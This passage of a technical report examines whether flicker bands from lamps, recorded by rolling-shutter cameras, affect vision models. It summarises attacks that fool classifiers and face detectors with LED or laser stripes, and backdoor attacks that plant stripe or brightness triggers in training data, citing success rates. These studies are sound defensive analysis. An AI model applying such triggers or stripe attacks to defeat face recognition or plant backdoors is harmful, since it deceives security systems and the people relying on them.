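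Banding depends on how the camera combines its frames. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) lists the combining scheme among the factors that determine how a flickering lamp looks in a picture. Verkada's *Troubleshoot Banding on Camera Feed* even recommends turning on wide dynamic range, a similar function, as the first remedy for dark bands on its indoor cameras. That may work on Verkada's hardware, but it would be poor general advice.

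### When the exposure is long enough but wrong

A camera set for the wrong region can still record bands, even at an exposure longer than a full cycle. A laptop bought in the United States and used in Germany may keep its 60 Hz setting, and Poplin and colleagues note that Japan has both mains frequencies. These bands are usually faint. In the earlier table, a lamp with a modulation depth of 0.3 gives a swing of about 6%, while an LED whose light falls to zero in every cycle would give about 19%. A wrong regional setting is therefore a plausible cause of mild bands, but it is unlikely to explain deep ones unless the lamp flickers unusually strongly.

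An exposure of 1/20 of a second contains whole cycles of both 100 and 120 Hz flicker, so it would work with either mains frequency. But it is too long for video at 30 frames a second, and it would blur a face that moved even slightly.

Dimmed LEDs cause more trouble because they can pulse at almost any frequency. The panel from the earlier example pulses at 250 Hz and is on for half of each cycle, so an exposure of 1/100 of a second covers two and a half cycles. Depending on when a row starts, it gets between 4 and 6 milliseconds of light. The rows therefore vary by up to 20% either side of their average, even though the anti-flicker setting is correct for the mains. An exposure of 1/50 of a second would cover five whole cycles and remove the bands, but a camera that only checks for flicker at 100 and 120 Hz won't choose that exposure to remove them.

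Sony offers a function for such lamps that adjusts the exposure time in very small steps, such as from 1/250.6 to 1/253.3 of a second. Some models can set the value automatically. On others, the photographer has to turn a dial until the bands fade from the screen, which is more practical at a concert than with an unattended camera at a door.

Sony's separate anti-flicker shooting function keeps the exposure short and delays it until the lamp is near its brightest. A fast mechanical shutter crosses the sensor in about 4 milliseconds, before the light fades. Most electronic shutters take several dozen milliseconds, so they run through dark moments whenever they start. The function also detects only 100 and 120 Hz flicker. Many dimmed LEDs flicker at hundreds or thousands of hertz. Sony says this of LEDs in general, but most of the LED products that Poplawski and Miller tested flickered at 120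 Hz.

Lamps on different grid phases all flicker at the same frequency, so an exposure lasting a whole number of flicker cycles cancels the flicker from every lamp. Waiting for the brightest moment works less well because the lamps peak at different times. Several phases can also make automatic detection harder, since the combined flicker is weaker and may not show up in the row averages. If the camera misses the flicker and chooses a short exposure, a face directly under one of the lamps can still have bands.

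Finally, some cameras don't use anti-flicker control. Engineers often fix an industrial camera's exposure so that its pictures are comparable, and researchers may do the same when they collect raw sensor data. A reviewer of libcamera's proposal asked for a note that the flicker setting has no effect in manual mode, as on Android.

A fixed-exposure system can instead synchronise its camera with the mains, as *A Powerline-Tuned Camera Trigger for AC Illumination Flickering Reduction* proposes. This would give every frame the same brightness with a global shutter, but with a rolling shutter, synchronisation alone would only hold the bands in place. That could be worse for face recognition than moving bands, because every picture of a person standing in the same spot would have the same bands.

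### Which lamps are now in use

Old fluorescent tubes are becoming rarer because governments are phasing out lamps that contain mercury. The European Union's exemptions for mercury in new T5 and T8 tubes, the usual office sizes, ended in August 2023. In the same year, the countries in the Minamata Convention, an international treaty on mercury, agreed to stop making and trading straight fluorescent tubes for general lighting. The deadline is the end of 2026 for tubes with an older type of phosphor and the end of 2027 for the rest. As of October 2026, new tubes are still legal in some countries.

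Neither rule requires anyone to remove a tube that is already installed. Buildings with magnetic ballasts, which cause the deepest flicker in conventional lighting, could keep using them until the tubes fail and the spares run out.

LEDs are replacing the tubes, and the EU limits their flicker too. Its lighting regulation, 2019/2020, uses the stroboscopic visibility measure (SVM), which estimates how easily people notice that moving objects seem to jump under a lamp. An average observer notices the effect half the time at a score of 1. Since September 2024, most mains-powered LED lamps for indoor use have had to score 0.4 or less at full brightness.

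For a smooth wave, the score is the lamp's modulation depth divided by the depth that people can just notice, which is about 0.26 at 100 Hz. The limit allows a modulation depth of up to about 0.1. At an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, this gives bands with a swing of 10%, or about 5% in the pixel values of a typical saved image. That is a third of the swing from the 0.3 lamp, so the limit helps cameras, although it was written for people.

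The limit helps less at higher frequencies. People notice fast flicker less easily, so the limit allows more of it, up to a modulation depth of about 0.29 for a smooth wave at 500 Hz. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second keeps almost two-thirds of that, a swing of about 19%, which is nearly twice what the limit allows at 100 Hz. Two lamps with the same score for human eyes can therefore look quite different in camera images. The limit also applies only at full brightness, so a lamp can pass the test and still pulse strongly when dimmed.

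Car makers have run into the same mismatch between lamps and cameras. *LED flicker (2018)* describes how LED lighting and car cameras developed largely separately and turned out to work badly together. Wittpahl and colleagues tested measures of flicker in the camera's image that a working group of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, had proposed for cars. The test-equipment maker Image Engineering says in *What is flicker in image quality?* that camera tests outside such specialised fields generally don't include flickering light.

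### How common are the bands?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often flicker bands occur in ordinary photographs, security footage or face recognition databases. The 4,000 real pictures in *BurstDeflicker* can't be used to estimate this, because Qu and colleagues chose short exposures to produce bands. Help pages from Mobotix and Verkada show that customers report the problem, but neither company says how often it occurs.

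Exposure times stored with photographs could give a rough upper limit on how many have flicker bands, if the cameras had the correct regional setting. An indoor picture taken at exactly 1/100 or 1/50 of a second on a 50 Hz supply should have no bands from ordinary mains lamps, so only pictures with other exposure times need checking. Many of those would also have no bands, because they were lit by daylight or steady lamps. Bands are harder to count directly in face databases, which often keep only one cropped picture from each occasion. Without a second frame to subtract, a soft dark band across a forehead can look much like the shadow of the person's fringe.

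## Do bands change what a trained vision model outputs?

Strong stripes can change what a vision model outputs. Researchers have used controlled lights to make a classifier mistake a coffee mug for perfume and to make face detectors miss nearly every face. Very little evidence exists for ordinary lamps. The closest experiment found a difference in object detection between flickering and steady light, but did not establish whether flicker bands caused it. Bands from typical office lamps are much weaker than the stripes in the attacks, so their effect is probably small in most pictures, but nobody seems to have measured it.

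### How a band could mislead a network

Under even lighting, a band multiplies the brightness of everything in a row by the same factor, so an eyebrow that reflects a third as much light as the skin beside it still reflects a third as much in a dark row.

Flicker bands change the brightness of rows relative to each other. For example, a dark band across the forehead can make a face lit from the front look as if it were lit from below.

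The first layers of most image networks respond to local differences such as edges, so it matters how abruptly the band's brightness changes. If R is the brightness of the scene and B is the band's factor, the difference between two neighbouring rows is roughly

B × (change in R) + R × (change in B)

The first part is the scene's own edge, which the band weakens or strengthens. The second part appears even on a blank wall.

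For a lamp with a modulation depth of 0.3 and a camera that gives 750 rows per band, the bands change the light by at most 0.25% from one row to the next. Shrinking a 1,000-row face to 100 rows makes the change ten times steeper, up to about 2.5% per row. After gamma correction, this is about two grey levels out of 255 on bright skin. The edge of an eyebrow can be dozens of levels, so these bands add gentle shading and hardly any edges.

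By contrast, with no other light in the room, the stripes from the dimmed LED panel in the earlier example go from fully lit to black over 75 rows. In the shrunken face, that transition takes up seven or eight rows, and a network could easily respond to it as an edge straight across the face.

Dark rows are also noisier because light arrives in randomly varying amounts, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows roughly with the square root of the light collected. A row that gets 70% of the average light has about 84% of the average ratio, a minor loss. Under an LED that dims to a tenth of its maximum, the darkest rows get less than a fifth of the average light and have a little over 40% of the average ratio. Faint details, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, could disappear in those rows, and brightening the picture afterwards would also brighten the noise.

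### Broad waves and fine stripes

An image is a sum of waves of different widths and directions. A smooth flicker band on a blank wall adds a single wave. In a detailed scene, the band multiplies the brightness of the image, which adds that wave and faint copies of the scene's details, shifted in frequency. The band's effect on a network therefore depends partly on how the network responds to waves of that width.

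Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how a classifier's errors depend on the width and direction of a wave added to its test pictures. They added one wave at a time, at the same strength, to every picture and counted the mistakes. A normally trained classifier of small pictures tolerated the broadest waves but was highly sensitive to the rest. Training on noisy pictures or adversarial perturbations made it much better with fine waves but worse with fog and reduced contrast, which affect broader areas of a picture.

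Mains bands are among the broadest waves on such a map. A full picture typically has three or four bands, while a network input 224 pixels high can hold up to 112 waves from top to bottom. A normally trained network should therefore be fairly robust to mains bands, and one hardened against fine noise might be less robust. This evidence is indirect because Yin and colleagues added waves to the picture, whereas a flickering lamp multiplies the picture's brightness.

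Fine stripes are more of a concern. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*, found that adding the same single wave to every picture could fool convolutional classifiers on many images. Köhler and colleagues, discussing their laser attack, argue that object detectors and face recognition rely heavily on fine detail, so narrow stripes do a lot of harm and a tint over the whole picture does little. By this argument, broad mains bands should be among the less harmful kinds of stripe.

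Köhler and colleagues attached a small classifier to the first layer of each of four object-detection networks and trained it to recognise frames with laser stripes. The classifiers correctly labelled 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames. The first layer's output therefore contains enough information to identify these strong stripes, although later layers might not use that information to detect objects.

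The standard tests of robustness don't include lamp flicker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 main kinds of corruption to photographs, including noise, blur, snow and compression. Its brightness and contrast tests change the whole picture at once. A later set, ImageNet-C-bar, from *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021), includes a grey wave of a single frequency, which is closer to flicker bands but doesn't imitate a lamp or a rolling shutter. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model handles flicker bands well.

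### Detection under real lamps

The closest to a direct test is in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022), which examines why object detectors give different counts on successive frames of the same scene. The scene contained motionless 3D models, so a perfect detector would have reported the same count every time. After ruling out movement and video compression, the experimenters added a flicker-free light. Removing movement, compression and flicker improved the results from YOLOv5 and EfficientDet, and the paper concludes that fluorescent flicker is "highly likely" to contribute to the fluctuations.

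This comparison uses real lamplight and real software, which makes it more relevant to offices than any of the attacks. But it compares two kinds of lighting, so it can't isolate the effect of flicker bands. Adding a light can also change a scene's brightness, colour and shadows. A fluorescent lamp can also make whole frames slightly brighter or darker without leaving visible bands, for example when a camera's exposure almost matches the flicker cycle.

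A steady count can also be wrong. When a camera records 120 Hz flicker at 30 frames a second, the bands stay almost still, so a dark band could hide the same object in every frame. Checking only for changes in the count between frames would miss that error.

The most useful finding may be that the counts still fluctuated noticeably under flicker-free light, with no movement or compression, as did face detection counts from three models. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold, so slight sensor noise can make an object with a score near the threshold appear and disappear from the results. Flicker bands could have the same effect on these objects. To show that the bands matter, an experiment would need to find more changes than noise alone produces.

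### A claim with weak support

Papers on removing flicker often state that flicker harms other vision software. *BurstDeflicker*, by Qu and colleagues, states that it impairs detection, tracking and recognition, and cites three works. Judging by their titles, these works are about detecting and locating a mobile device through a wall, predicting risk from indoor tracking data, and recognising indoor scenes, and none of them is a study of flicker.

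Qu and colleagues make a similar claim in *It Takes Two*. One of the works they cite there is about removing artefacts caused by surgical lighting from video, which is at least a related problem. Another is about detecting tampering with surveillance cameras. A tampering alarm might well react to changes in brightness, but that would not show that an object detector fails under office lamps.

Neither paper's main experiments test the claim. Both measure how closely a restored picture matches a flicker-free one, and *BurstDeflicker* also uses automatic scores of visual quality. These measures are sensible for photography, but they can't show whether a detector would find the same objects before and after restoration, since a dark band can spoil a photograph without changing what a network recognises in it.

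The claim is still plausible, and a researcher could test it fairly easily with the pictures in *BurstDeflicker*, which include bursts of ten frames where the scene and camera settings stay the same while the bands move. The researcher could run a detector on all ten frames and check whether it stops detecting objects when a dark band reaches them. Comparing frames within a burst would be fairer than comparing them with the long-exposure picture, because that picture also differs in noise. The researcher would also need similar bursts under steady light to measure how often detections change without bands.

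Köhler and colleagues' method of scoring a detector would work here without hand labelling. They use the boxes the detector draws on the clean picture as the reference, and count an object as hidden if no box on the striped picture overlaps its original box by more than half of the two boxes' combined area. For flicker bands, the reference could be the frame in which the object is brightest.

### LED signs and traffic lights

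Flicker is a more serious problem for car cameras because traffic lights and LED speed signs are themselves flickering lamps. If the camera takes a frame while the lamp is dark, the signal or speed limit is missing from the image.

An LED sign that pulses 100 times a second and is lit for a quarter of each cycle is dark for 7.5 milliseconds at a time. A one-millisecond exposure that starts at a random moment falls entirely within a dark period 65% of the time. If the sign is distant, it covers only a few dozen sensor rows, which the camera reads in less than a millisecond, so the whole sign can look switched off. No recognition software could read the sign from that frame. An exposure of 1/100 of a second would always capture as much light as one full pulse.

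This is why car makers care about LED flicker, but we can infer little from it about a face under a ceiling lamp. The face reflects light from every lamp and window in the room, and usually remains visible in the dark rows. The measures that Wittpahl and colleagues tested for the IEEE working group also concern how a flickering lamp looks in the camera's image, so a poor score doesn't show how often a detector misreads a sign.

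*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combines the two situations. The attacker's LEDs light an ordinary reflective sign so that the camera records coloured stripes. The paper is therefore evidence about controlled light, like the studies of mugs and faces below.

### Stripes made on purpose

Three studies give a rough upper limit on how much bands from a ceiling lamp can change a model's output, because they all use light that makes the bands more harmful than a ceiling lamp would.

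| Source of the stripes | Effect on the rows | Width of the stripes | How the pattern came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube on an old magnetic ballast | Brightness swings by up to about 40% either side of average | One or two broad bands across a face | By accident |
| Sayles and colleagues | Red, green and blue light each vary from off to full | Much narrower, in several colours | A program optimised it to fool the classifier |
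| Köhler and colleagues | A laser adds light directly to the sensor | From one stripe in a frame to many narrow ones | The researchers chose the most harmful rate, with random positions |
| Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* | Dark rows can go nearly black | Several stripes across a face | A search over widths, spacings and angles |

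Sayles and colleagues' attack was the most carefully tailored. They photographed a coffee mug from many angles, and ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, labelled it "perfume" in 84% of 167 pictures at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second and in 72% of 194 pictures at 1/750 of a second. Without the attack, the classifier recognised the mug in every comparison picture, with an average confidence of 68%.

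Even an optimised pattern couldn't produce every label the researchers might want, so they had to choose wrong labels that stripes already pushed the classifier towards. In simulation, the classifier labelled the mug "perfume" 99% of the time but "pill bottle" only 23%, and it labelled a football "thimble" 10% of the time. Stripes that run the full width of a picture give only limited control over the label. An untuned lamp is much less likely to push a classifier consistently towards one particular wrong label, although it could still lower the classifier's confidence in the right one.

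The attack also became weaker as the other light in the room got brighter relative to the LEDs, even though the researchers computed a new pattern for each level. It stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. Mains lighting can still produce clear bands at exposures too long for the attack, because lengthening the exposure blurs fast changes first and mains flicker is slow by comparison. According to the band formula, an exposure of 1/250 of a second preserves about three-quarters of a 100 Hz lamp's brightness swing in the picture.

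Sayles and colleagues mention mains flicker only as possible interference with their own signal. They suggest including it in the optimisation so that the attack still works. They did not test how the classifier behaves under mains flicker alone.

Köhler and colleagues report that object detectors missed up to 75% of objects in a simulation. They recorded laser patterns with a surveillance camera and laid them over frames from 75 driving and surveillance videos, which gave about seven million altered frames for two detectors. They also produced stripes on seven rolling-shutter cameras, but not on an eighth camera with a global shutter.

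At the most harmful stripe rate, with an exposure suited to a cloudy day outdoors, the detector Faster R-CNN lost 51% of the objects it had found in the clean frames, and SSD, a faster but less accurate detector, lost 82%. The paper's conclusion gives "up to 75%" for SSD, but its results section reports up to 90% in the most extreme setting. The two detectors differ enough that a single failure rate can't represent vision models in general.

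These stripes weren't aimed at particular objects, so a pattern can hide objects without being tailored to the picture. In that respect, the laser is more like a lamp than Sayles and colleagues' LEDs are. But mains bands are few and wide, and stripes like that hid far fewer objects than many narrow ones covering the same area. Small objects were affected most. The laser also adds light to the picture, which can wash out detail completely, whereas a dark flicker band dims each row but preserves the relative differences within it. A ceiling lamp would also have little effect in the daylight scenes that Köhler and colleagues used.

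Fang and colleagues lit the faces of three volunteers with an LED lamp that switched rapidly on and off, and photographed them with a phone from 18 to 28 centimetres away. The face detectors MTCNN and RetinaFace missed every striped face, and Dlib missed between about 93% and 98%. All three had found every face under normal light from the same kind of lamp. Changing the distance made little difference. Tilting the camera so that the stripes crossed the face at another angle made Dlib miss every face too.

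Narrower stripes usually did not prevent the detectors from finding the face, but they disrupted comparisons between faces. Two different people, both photographed under the stripes, matched in 69% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the recognition network and stripe width. The ArcFace network matched them in 69% of comparisons with the finest stripes and 100% with slightly wider ones. The percentages are consistent with 300 comparisons per setting, but these came from only three possible pairs of people, so establishing exact rates would require many more faces.

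Fang and colleagues report that the attack still worked with light from windows and ordinary lamps in the room, but they give no success rates for it. They used a very short exposure and a lamp close to the face, which both keep the stripes dark and sharp. If a ceiling tube lit the same face, the eyes and mouth would still be visible in the darkest rows of the image.

None of the three studies deepens broad, mains-like bands step by step until a model starts to fail. Sayles and colleagues' test with more room light comes closest, but they re-optimised the pattern each time. So it isn't clear whether a swing of 30% has no effect, changes the output in a few borderline cases or causes regular errors.

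Fang and colleagues' results are more worrying for panels dimmed by pulsing than for other ordinary lights. The results make it plausible that a face detector would fail under such a panel if the exposure was short and the room had little other light.

### Newer models

The networks in these attack studies mostly date from 2015 to 2020. Current systems often use other designs and much more training data, some of which probably includes photographs with flicker bands. These differences may make them more tolerant of bands, but a model can also learn false associations from stripes in its training data.

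As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested flicker bands on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Their failures could differ from a detector's. For example, a model might identify every object correctly but describe the bands as shadows from a window blind, or conclude that a lamp in the scene is broken. A test that only counted recognised objects would miss these mistakes. Such models can also word their answers differently each time, so a researcher would have to repeat the same question about an unchanged frame several times before attributing a different answer to the bands.

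## Can a model learn bands as a cue during training?

A model can learn flicker bands as a shortcut cue if it can detect them and they occur mostly with one label in the training data. Researchers have detected mains flicker in single photographs and have trained networks to associate artificial stripes and brightness waves with a label. These results make it plausible that a model could learn lamp flicker by accident, but none of the experiments below tested this by training a model on bands from ordinary lamps that happened to go with one label.

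### Detecting bands in a single picture

In *Invisible Geo-Location Signature in a Single Image*, Wong, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu (2018) tried to tell from one photograph whether the local mains frequency was 50 or 60 Hz. The frequency narrows down where the picture was taken. This could help police and journalists, since anyone can edit the location stored in a file and many indoor pictures show no landmarks.

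The method relies on areas of nearly constant brightness, such as a plain wall. Without flicker, almost all the pixels in a column down that wall have the same value. Flicker spreads the values out, which raises the column's entropy, a measure of how varied they are. The method takes several columns, subtracts a wave that matches 50 Hz mains, and adjusts the wave's strength and starting point to minimize the columns' total entropy. It then does the same for 60 Hz and picks the frequency with the lower total.

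On pictures with flicker added by computer, the method worked better as the flicker got stronger, but did no better than guessing at amplitudes of 0.5 and 1 grey level out of 256. On real indoor pictures from phones, it began to fail when the amplitude fell to 10 levels. It also needed at least eight columns to be reliable. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the simulated and real results.

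Real lamps can produce bands above or below that limit. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second and no other light, a lamp with a modulation depth of 0.3 would produce bands with an amplitude of about 18 levels on a mid-grey wall, and an LED at the European limit would produce about 6. These figures are calculated. A trained network might do better or worse than the entropy method.

A method that only chooses between 50 and 60 Hz picks one even for a picture taken in sunshine. *Invisible Geolocation Signature Extraction From a Single Image* (Choi, Wong and colleagues, 2022) therefore first tests whether a picture contains mains flicker, and estimates the frequency only if it does.

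Mains frequency is harder to determine from a picture if the camera is unknown, because band width also depends on the camera's line time. For example, bands are 833 rows wide both under 100 Hz flicker with a line time of 12 microseconds and under 120 Hz flicker with a line time of 10 microseconds.

Cropping faces and resizing them to the same height also makes the mains frequency harder to identify. On the camera from the earlier example, a face 1,000 rows high under 100 Hz flicker has 1.3 bands, and so does a face 833 rows high under 120 Hz flicker, so the bands look the same after resizing. A face recognition network would therefore probably learn to detect bands more easily than to tell which mains frequency caused them, unless everyone stands at the same distance from the same type of camera.

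Networks can learn to detect stronger lighting artefacts from fairly few examples. For *DynOLAT*, Liu, ShenTu and colleagues (2026) filmed people in a studio that switched rapidly between even lighting and a single light. If the switch came while a rolling shutter was reading a frame, part of the frame showed the old lighting and the rest showed the new. The researchers had to find and exclude these frames.

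Simple methods didn't work because video compression blurred the boundary between the two parts, and a single light shining towards the camera could make a frame brighter than the even lighting did. Liu and colleagues instead labelled 1,000 frames as evenly lit, lit by one light, or affected by the rolling shutter, and trained a classifier on them. They describe its accuracy as "near-perfect" but give no figure. Its input images were 512 by 512 pixels, because shrinking them further could have destroyed the boundary's fine detail.

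That artefact is a complete change of lighting partway through a frame, so it is much stronger than most mains flicker. The laser stripes that Köhler and colleagues' small classifiers detected were also strong. Mains bands are broad enough to survive when the image is shrunk, but they are fainter and easier to confuse with ordinary shadows. Networks can probably detect deep mains bands, but it's unclear how well they detect fainter ones.

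### Teaching a network to associate a stripe with a label

*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) describes an attack that leaves all the training labels correct, whereas many backdoor attacks depend on false ones. The researchers chose a target class and added a faint wave only to some of the training pictures in that class. The network could then learn the wave as a sign of the class, and an attacker could later add it to a picture of something else to make the network give that picture the target label.

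This is close to what could happen by accident in an office, where all the labels are correct and one class simply has more bands than the others. The wave's strength is also realistic, since its amplitude on traffic signs was 20 grey levels, about the same as the calculated bands from the 0.3 lamp on a mid-grey wall. Barni and colleagues found that a stronger wave at test time made the attack more effective, so the wave in the training pictures could stay faint.

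The wave still differs from lamp flicker in important ways. *UltraClean* (2023), a paper about defending networks against backdoors, gives its formula as

added brightness = Δ × sin(2π × column × f / number of columns)

where Δ is the strength and f is the number of waves across the picture. The brightness changes from column to column, so the stripes are vertical, while a webcam records horizontal flicker bands. A network can learn stripes in either direction, so this probably matters little. It matters more that the formula has no variable starting point. Every striped picture of the same size has its light and dark stripes in exactly the same places, which makes them easier to learn than bands that move. The traffic signs also had six waves across the picture, whereas mains flicker usually puts only one or two bands on a face.

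In *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection* (2019), Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues attacked a liveness check that distinguishes a real face from a replayed video of one. Their trigger made whole frames brighter and dimmer in a slow, regular cycle, so that the network would accept a replayed video as a live person.

When the researchers also changed the labels, altering as little as 3% of the training data was enough. With correct labels, they had to alter at least 20% to see a significant effect, and even at 50%, their best reported attack succeeded slightly more than half the time. The results with correct labels are the relevant ones, because accidental lamp flicker doesn't change labels. But an accidental cue could affect a much larger share of a class. If an employer takes every picture of someone in the same badly lit office, nearly all of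 those pictures could have bands.

Some of the brightness changes were no larger than those from real lamps. At one training strength, pixel values varied by about 5% either side of their average, as they would under an LED at the European limit with a very short exposure.

Bhalerao and colleagues tested waves between 0.25 and 6 Hz, and mains flicker can also appear in this range on video. For example, 100 Hz flicker filmed at 24 frames a second looks like a 4 Hz wave, because the lamp completes four and a sixth cycles between frames. The tested waves resemble what a global-shutter camera would record, but the experiment didn't test the moving bands from a rolling shutter. The researchers suggest that someone could plant the backdoor by altering the room lighting during enrolment, but they only altered the videos by computer.

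Both experiments show that networks can learn regular patterns about as strong as those from real lamps. But the researchers chose the patterns and repeated them more consistently than ordinary lighting would.

### Cues that nobody planted

A naturally occurring trigger is an ordinary feature of a dataset that affects a model the way a planted trigger does. For example, if nearly every surgeon in a set of training pictures wears a mask, a model may label anyone in a mask as a surgeon. Nobody has tampered with the data, so a search for altered files or false labels would find nothing wrong.

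Lighting can cause similar problems. Liu and colleagues report that their video model overfitted when trained with a single fixed light direction, because it failed to separate the effects of lighting from those of movement. They therefore alternated between two directions in each recording. This problem came from the light's direction rather than flicker, but it shows how a model can overfit to a lighting condition that stays the same throughout training.

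In a closer case, from video forensics, analysts estimate the mains frequency of a clip by looking for a peak at 100 or 120 Hz in its brightness signal. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* explains that automatic exposure and video compression can also change the brightness slightly from one frame to the next. These changes produce peaks at multiples of the frame rate. 100 Hz is a multiple of 25 frames a second, and 120 Hz is a multiple of both 24 and 30, so an analyst can mistake a peak from the frame rate for mains flicker.

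The paper's survey included AI-generated clips, which no real lamp had lit. All 100 clips from a generator that runs at 25 frames a second gave a mains frequency of 50 Hz. For each of four generators that run at 24 or 30 frames a second, 95% to 100% of the clips gave 60 Hz.

A trained network made the same mistake. The researchers taught it to recognise genuine footage by adding artificial mains flicker to flicker-free video. They then tested it on 40 synthetic examples that had frame-rate peaks but no mains flicker, and it labelled all 40 genuine. A second version, trained with frame-rate peaks as a separate class, identified all 40 correctly. The test was small and artificial, but the first network had clearly learned a cue broader than mains flicker.

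The same confusion could affect a model that appears to have learned to infer location from mains frequency. Broadcasters in countries with 50 Hz mains traditionally film at 25 frames a second, and those in countries with 60 Hz mains at about 30. A model trained on their footage could identify the region from the frame rate alone, and testing it on more footage from the same broadcasters wouldn't show that it was doing so.

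A model is more likely to learn a shortcut when the proper features are hard to see. *UltraClean* describes an attack that uses this deliberately. The attacker first makes some training pictures harder to classify and then adds the trigger, so that the network relies more on the trigger. Small, dim or noisy pictures of faces might have the same effect by accident. Short exposures indoors tend to produce both noise and bands, so the hardest pictures may also have the clearest bands.

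### A hypothetical example

Suppose a delivery company trains a model to recognise damaged parcels. Staff photograph 95% of the damaged parcels at a returns desk under old fluorescent tubes, which cause flicker bands in the images. They photograph 95% of the intact parcels in daylight at a loading bay, so those images have no bands. They photograph the remaining 5% of each class at the other location.

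The company tests the model on a random sample of pictures that it held back from training. The parcel's condition is obvious in 80% of all pictures. The table compares three imaginary models on this sample and on new pictures for which staff swapped the two places.

| What the model uses | Accuracy on a random split | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bands only | 95% | 5% |
| The parcel if its condition is obvious, otherwise bands | 99% | 81% |
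| The parcel if its condition is obvious, otherwise a guess | 90% | 90% |

The second model gets the obvious 80% right in both tests. For the other 20%, it relies on the bands and gets 95% right in the first test but only 5% in the second. It therefore scores 9 points higher than the model that ignores bands in the first test, and 9 points lower after the swap. The random split doesn't show this problem because its pictures have the same link between bands and damage as the training data.

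A real drop in accuracy after such a swap wouldn't prove that the model had learned the bands. The returns desk and the loading bay also differ in background, colour and shadows, and the model could have learned any of these.

For a cleaner comparison, suppose a Japanese company has offices with similar rooms in Tokyo, on 50 Hz mains, and Osaka, on 60 Hz, and enrols 100 people in each. All the cameras use the 50 Hz setting and an exposure of 1/100 of a second, so only the Osaka pictures have bands. With a lamp of modulation depth 0.3, the bands have an amplitude of only about 3 grey levels on a mid-grey surface, so the example assumes that the network can detect very faint bands.

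Suppose a model that names the person in a picture recognises 90% of the faces without difficulty and can't decide between two people in the other 10%. In about half of the difficult cases, the two candidates work in different offices, and the bands show which one is correct. In the other half, the model has to guess, so it is right 97.5% of the time on a random split. If everyone is photographed in the other office instead, the bands point to the wrong person whenever the candidates work in different offices, and accuracy drops to 92.5%. A model that ignored the bands would score 95% in both tests.

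The bands do less damage here than in the parcel example because they reveal only someone's office.

### Why a model might ignore the bands

The main argument against a model learning flicker bands by accident is that they usually fall in different places from one picture to the next, so the model can't learn, for example, that a dark band across the forehead means the picture was taken in Osaka.

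The effect of random positions can be calculated. On an evenly lit wall, the brightness of row y is

b × [1 + a cos(2πy/P + φ)]

where b is the average brightness, a is the depth of the bands, P is their spacing in rows and φ sets their position. Suppose a network multiplies each row's brightness by cos(2πy/P) and averages the results over a whole number of bands. It gets

C = (ba/2) cos φ

If it uses a sine instead, it gets

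S = −(ba/2) sin φ

When φ is random, C and S both average zero over many pictures, so neither is useful by itself. But C² + S² is always (ba/2)², wherever the bands are. A network can approximate this sum by combining the outputs of several filters, as image networks commonly do. Random positions therefore make bands harder to learn, but a network can still use them as a cue.

Bands are harder to detect on a face than on a wall. With only 1.3 bands, the averaging doesn't cover a whole number of cycles, and the face has its own broad light and dark areas. Dark hair above a pale forehead, for example, can resemble part of a band. The network would need enough examples to learn to distinguish bands from hair, shadows and differences in pose.

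Many pictures taken under flickering lamps have no visible bands. If only 30% of the pictures from an office have bands, the cue can help with at most that 30%. A model might still learn it, but the benefit would be smaller.

Augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures, may help less than expected. Flipping a picture left to right leaves horizontal bands unchanged, and brightening the whole picture doesn't remove them. Random cropping and resizing change the bands' position and width, so a model can't rely on an exact pattern, but most crops still contain some banding. Barni and colleagues used standard augmentation, and their attack still worked. Adding random bands to pictures from every class would target the problem more directly.

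The size and variety of the training data probably matter more. A large face dataset may show each person in many places, so no single lighting condition identifies them. The risk is higher when an organisation trains or adapts a model with a few pictures from its own offices, particularly if it photographs each person only once.

### The training experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would change only the flicker. Researchers could use two identical fluorescent tubes, one on an old magnetic ballast and the other on an electronic ballast with little low-frequency ripple. Only the first should cause deep bands. The researchers would match the tubes' average brightness and colour, fix the camera's exposure at 1/1000 of a second, and take every picture against the same background.

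They would then photograph two classes of similar objects and train two networks:

- For the first network, 95% of class A's pictures and 5% of class B's come from the flickering tube.
- For the second, half of each class's pictures come from the flickering tube, so the bands don't predict the class.

The researchers should photograph new test objects, each under both tubes. If the first network predicts class A more often under the flickering tube, it may have learned the cue. But bands could also change its predictions simply by degrading the picture. The change in the second network's predictions measures that effect, so the important result is how much more the first network shifts towards class A than the second does.

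Repeating the experiment with the classes reversed would show whether the bands caused the shift. If so, a third network trained on pictures in which class B usually has the bands should move its answers towards B. The researchers should also train each network several times from different random starting points, since two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance.

A cheaper trial could use existing pictures. Choi published images with synthetic mains flicker alongside the 2022 paper, but a positive result with these would apply only to simulated bands. The pictures from Qu and colleagues are real, but a network could learn the difference in noise between them and their flicker-free versions instead of the bands. All the frames from one scene should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the network can't score well by remembering the scene.

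The most useful experiment would vary both the depth of the bands and how strongly they correlate with the label. If a network didn't learn to use even deep bands that appeared in every picture of one class and none of the other, ordinary office lighting would be unlikely to create a shortcut in a similar model. If it did, the researchers could add steady light until the effect disappeared, then compare the band depth at that point with measurements from real offices.

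## Can shared bands make two different people's faces match?

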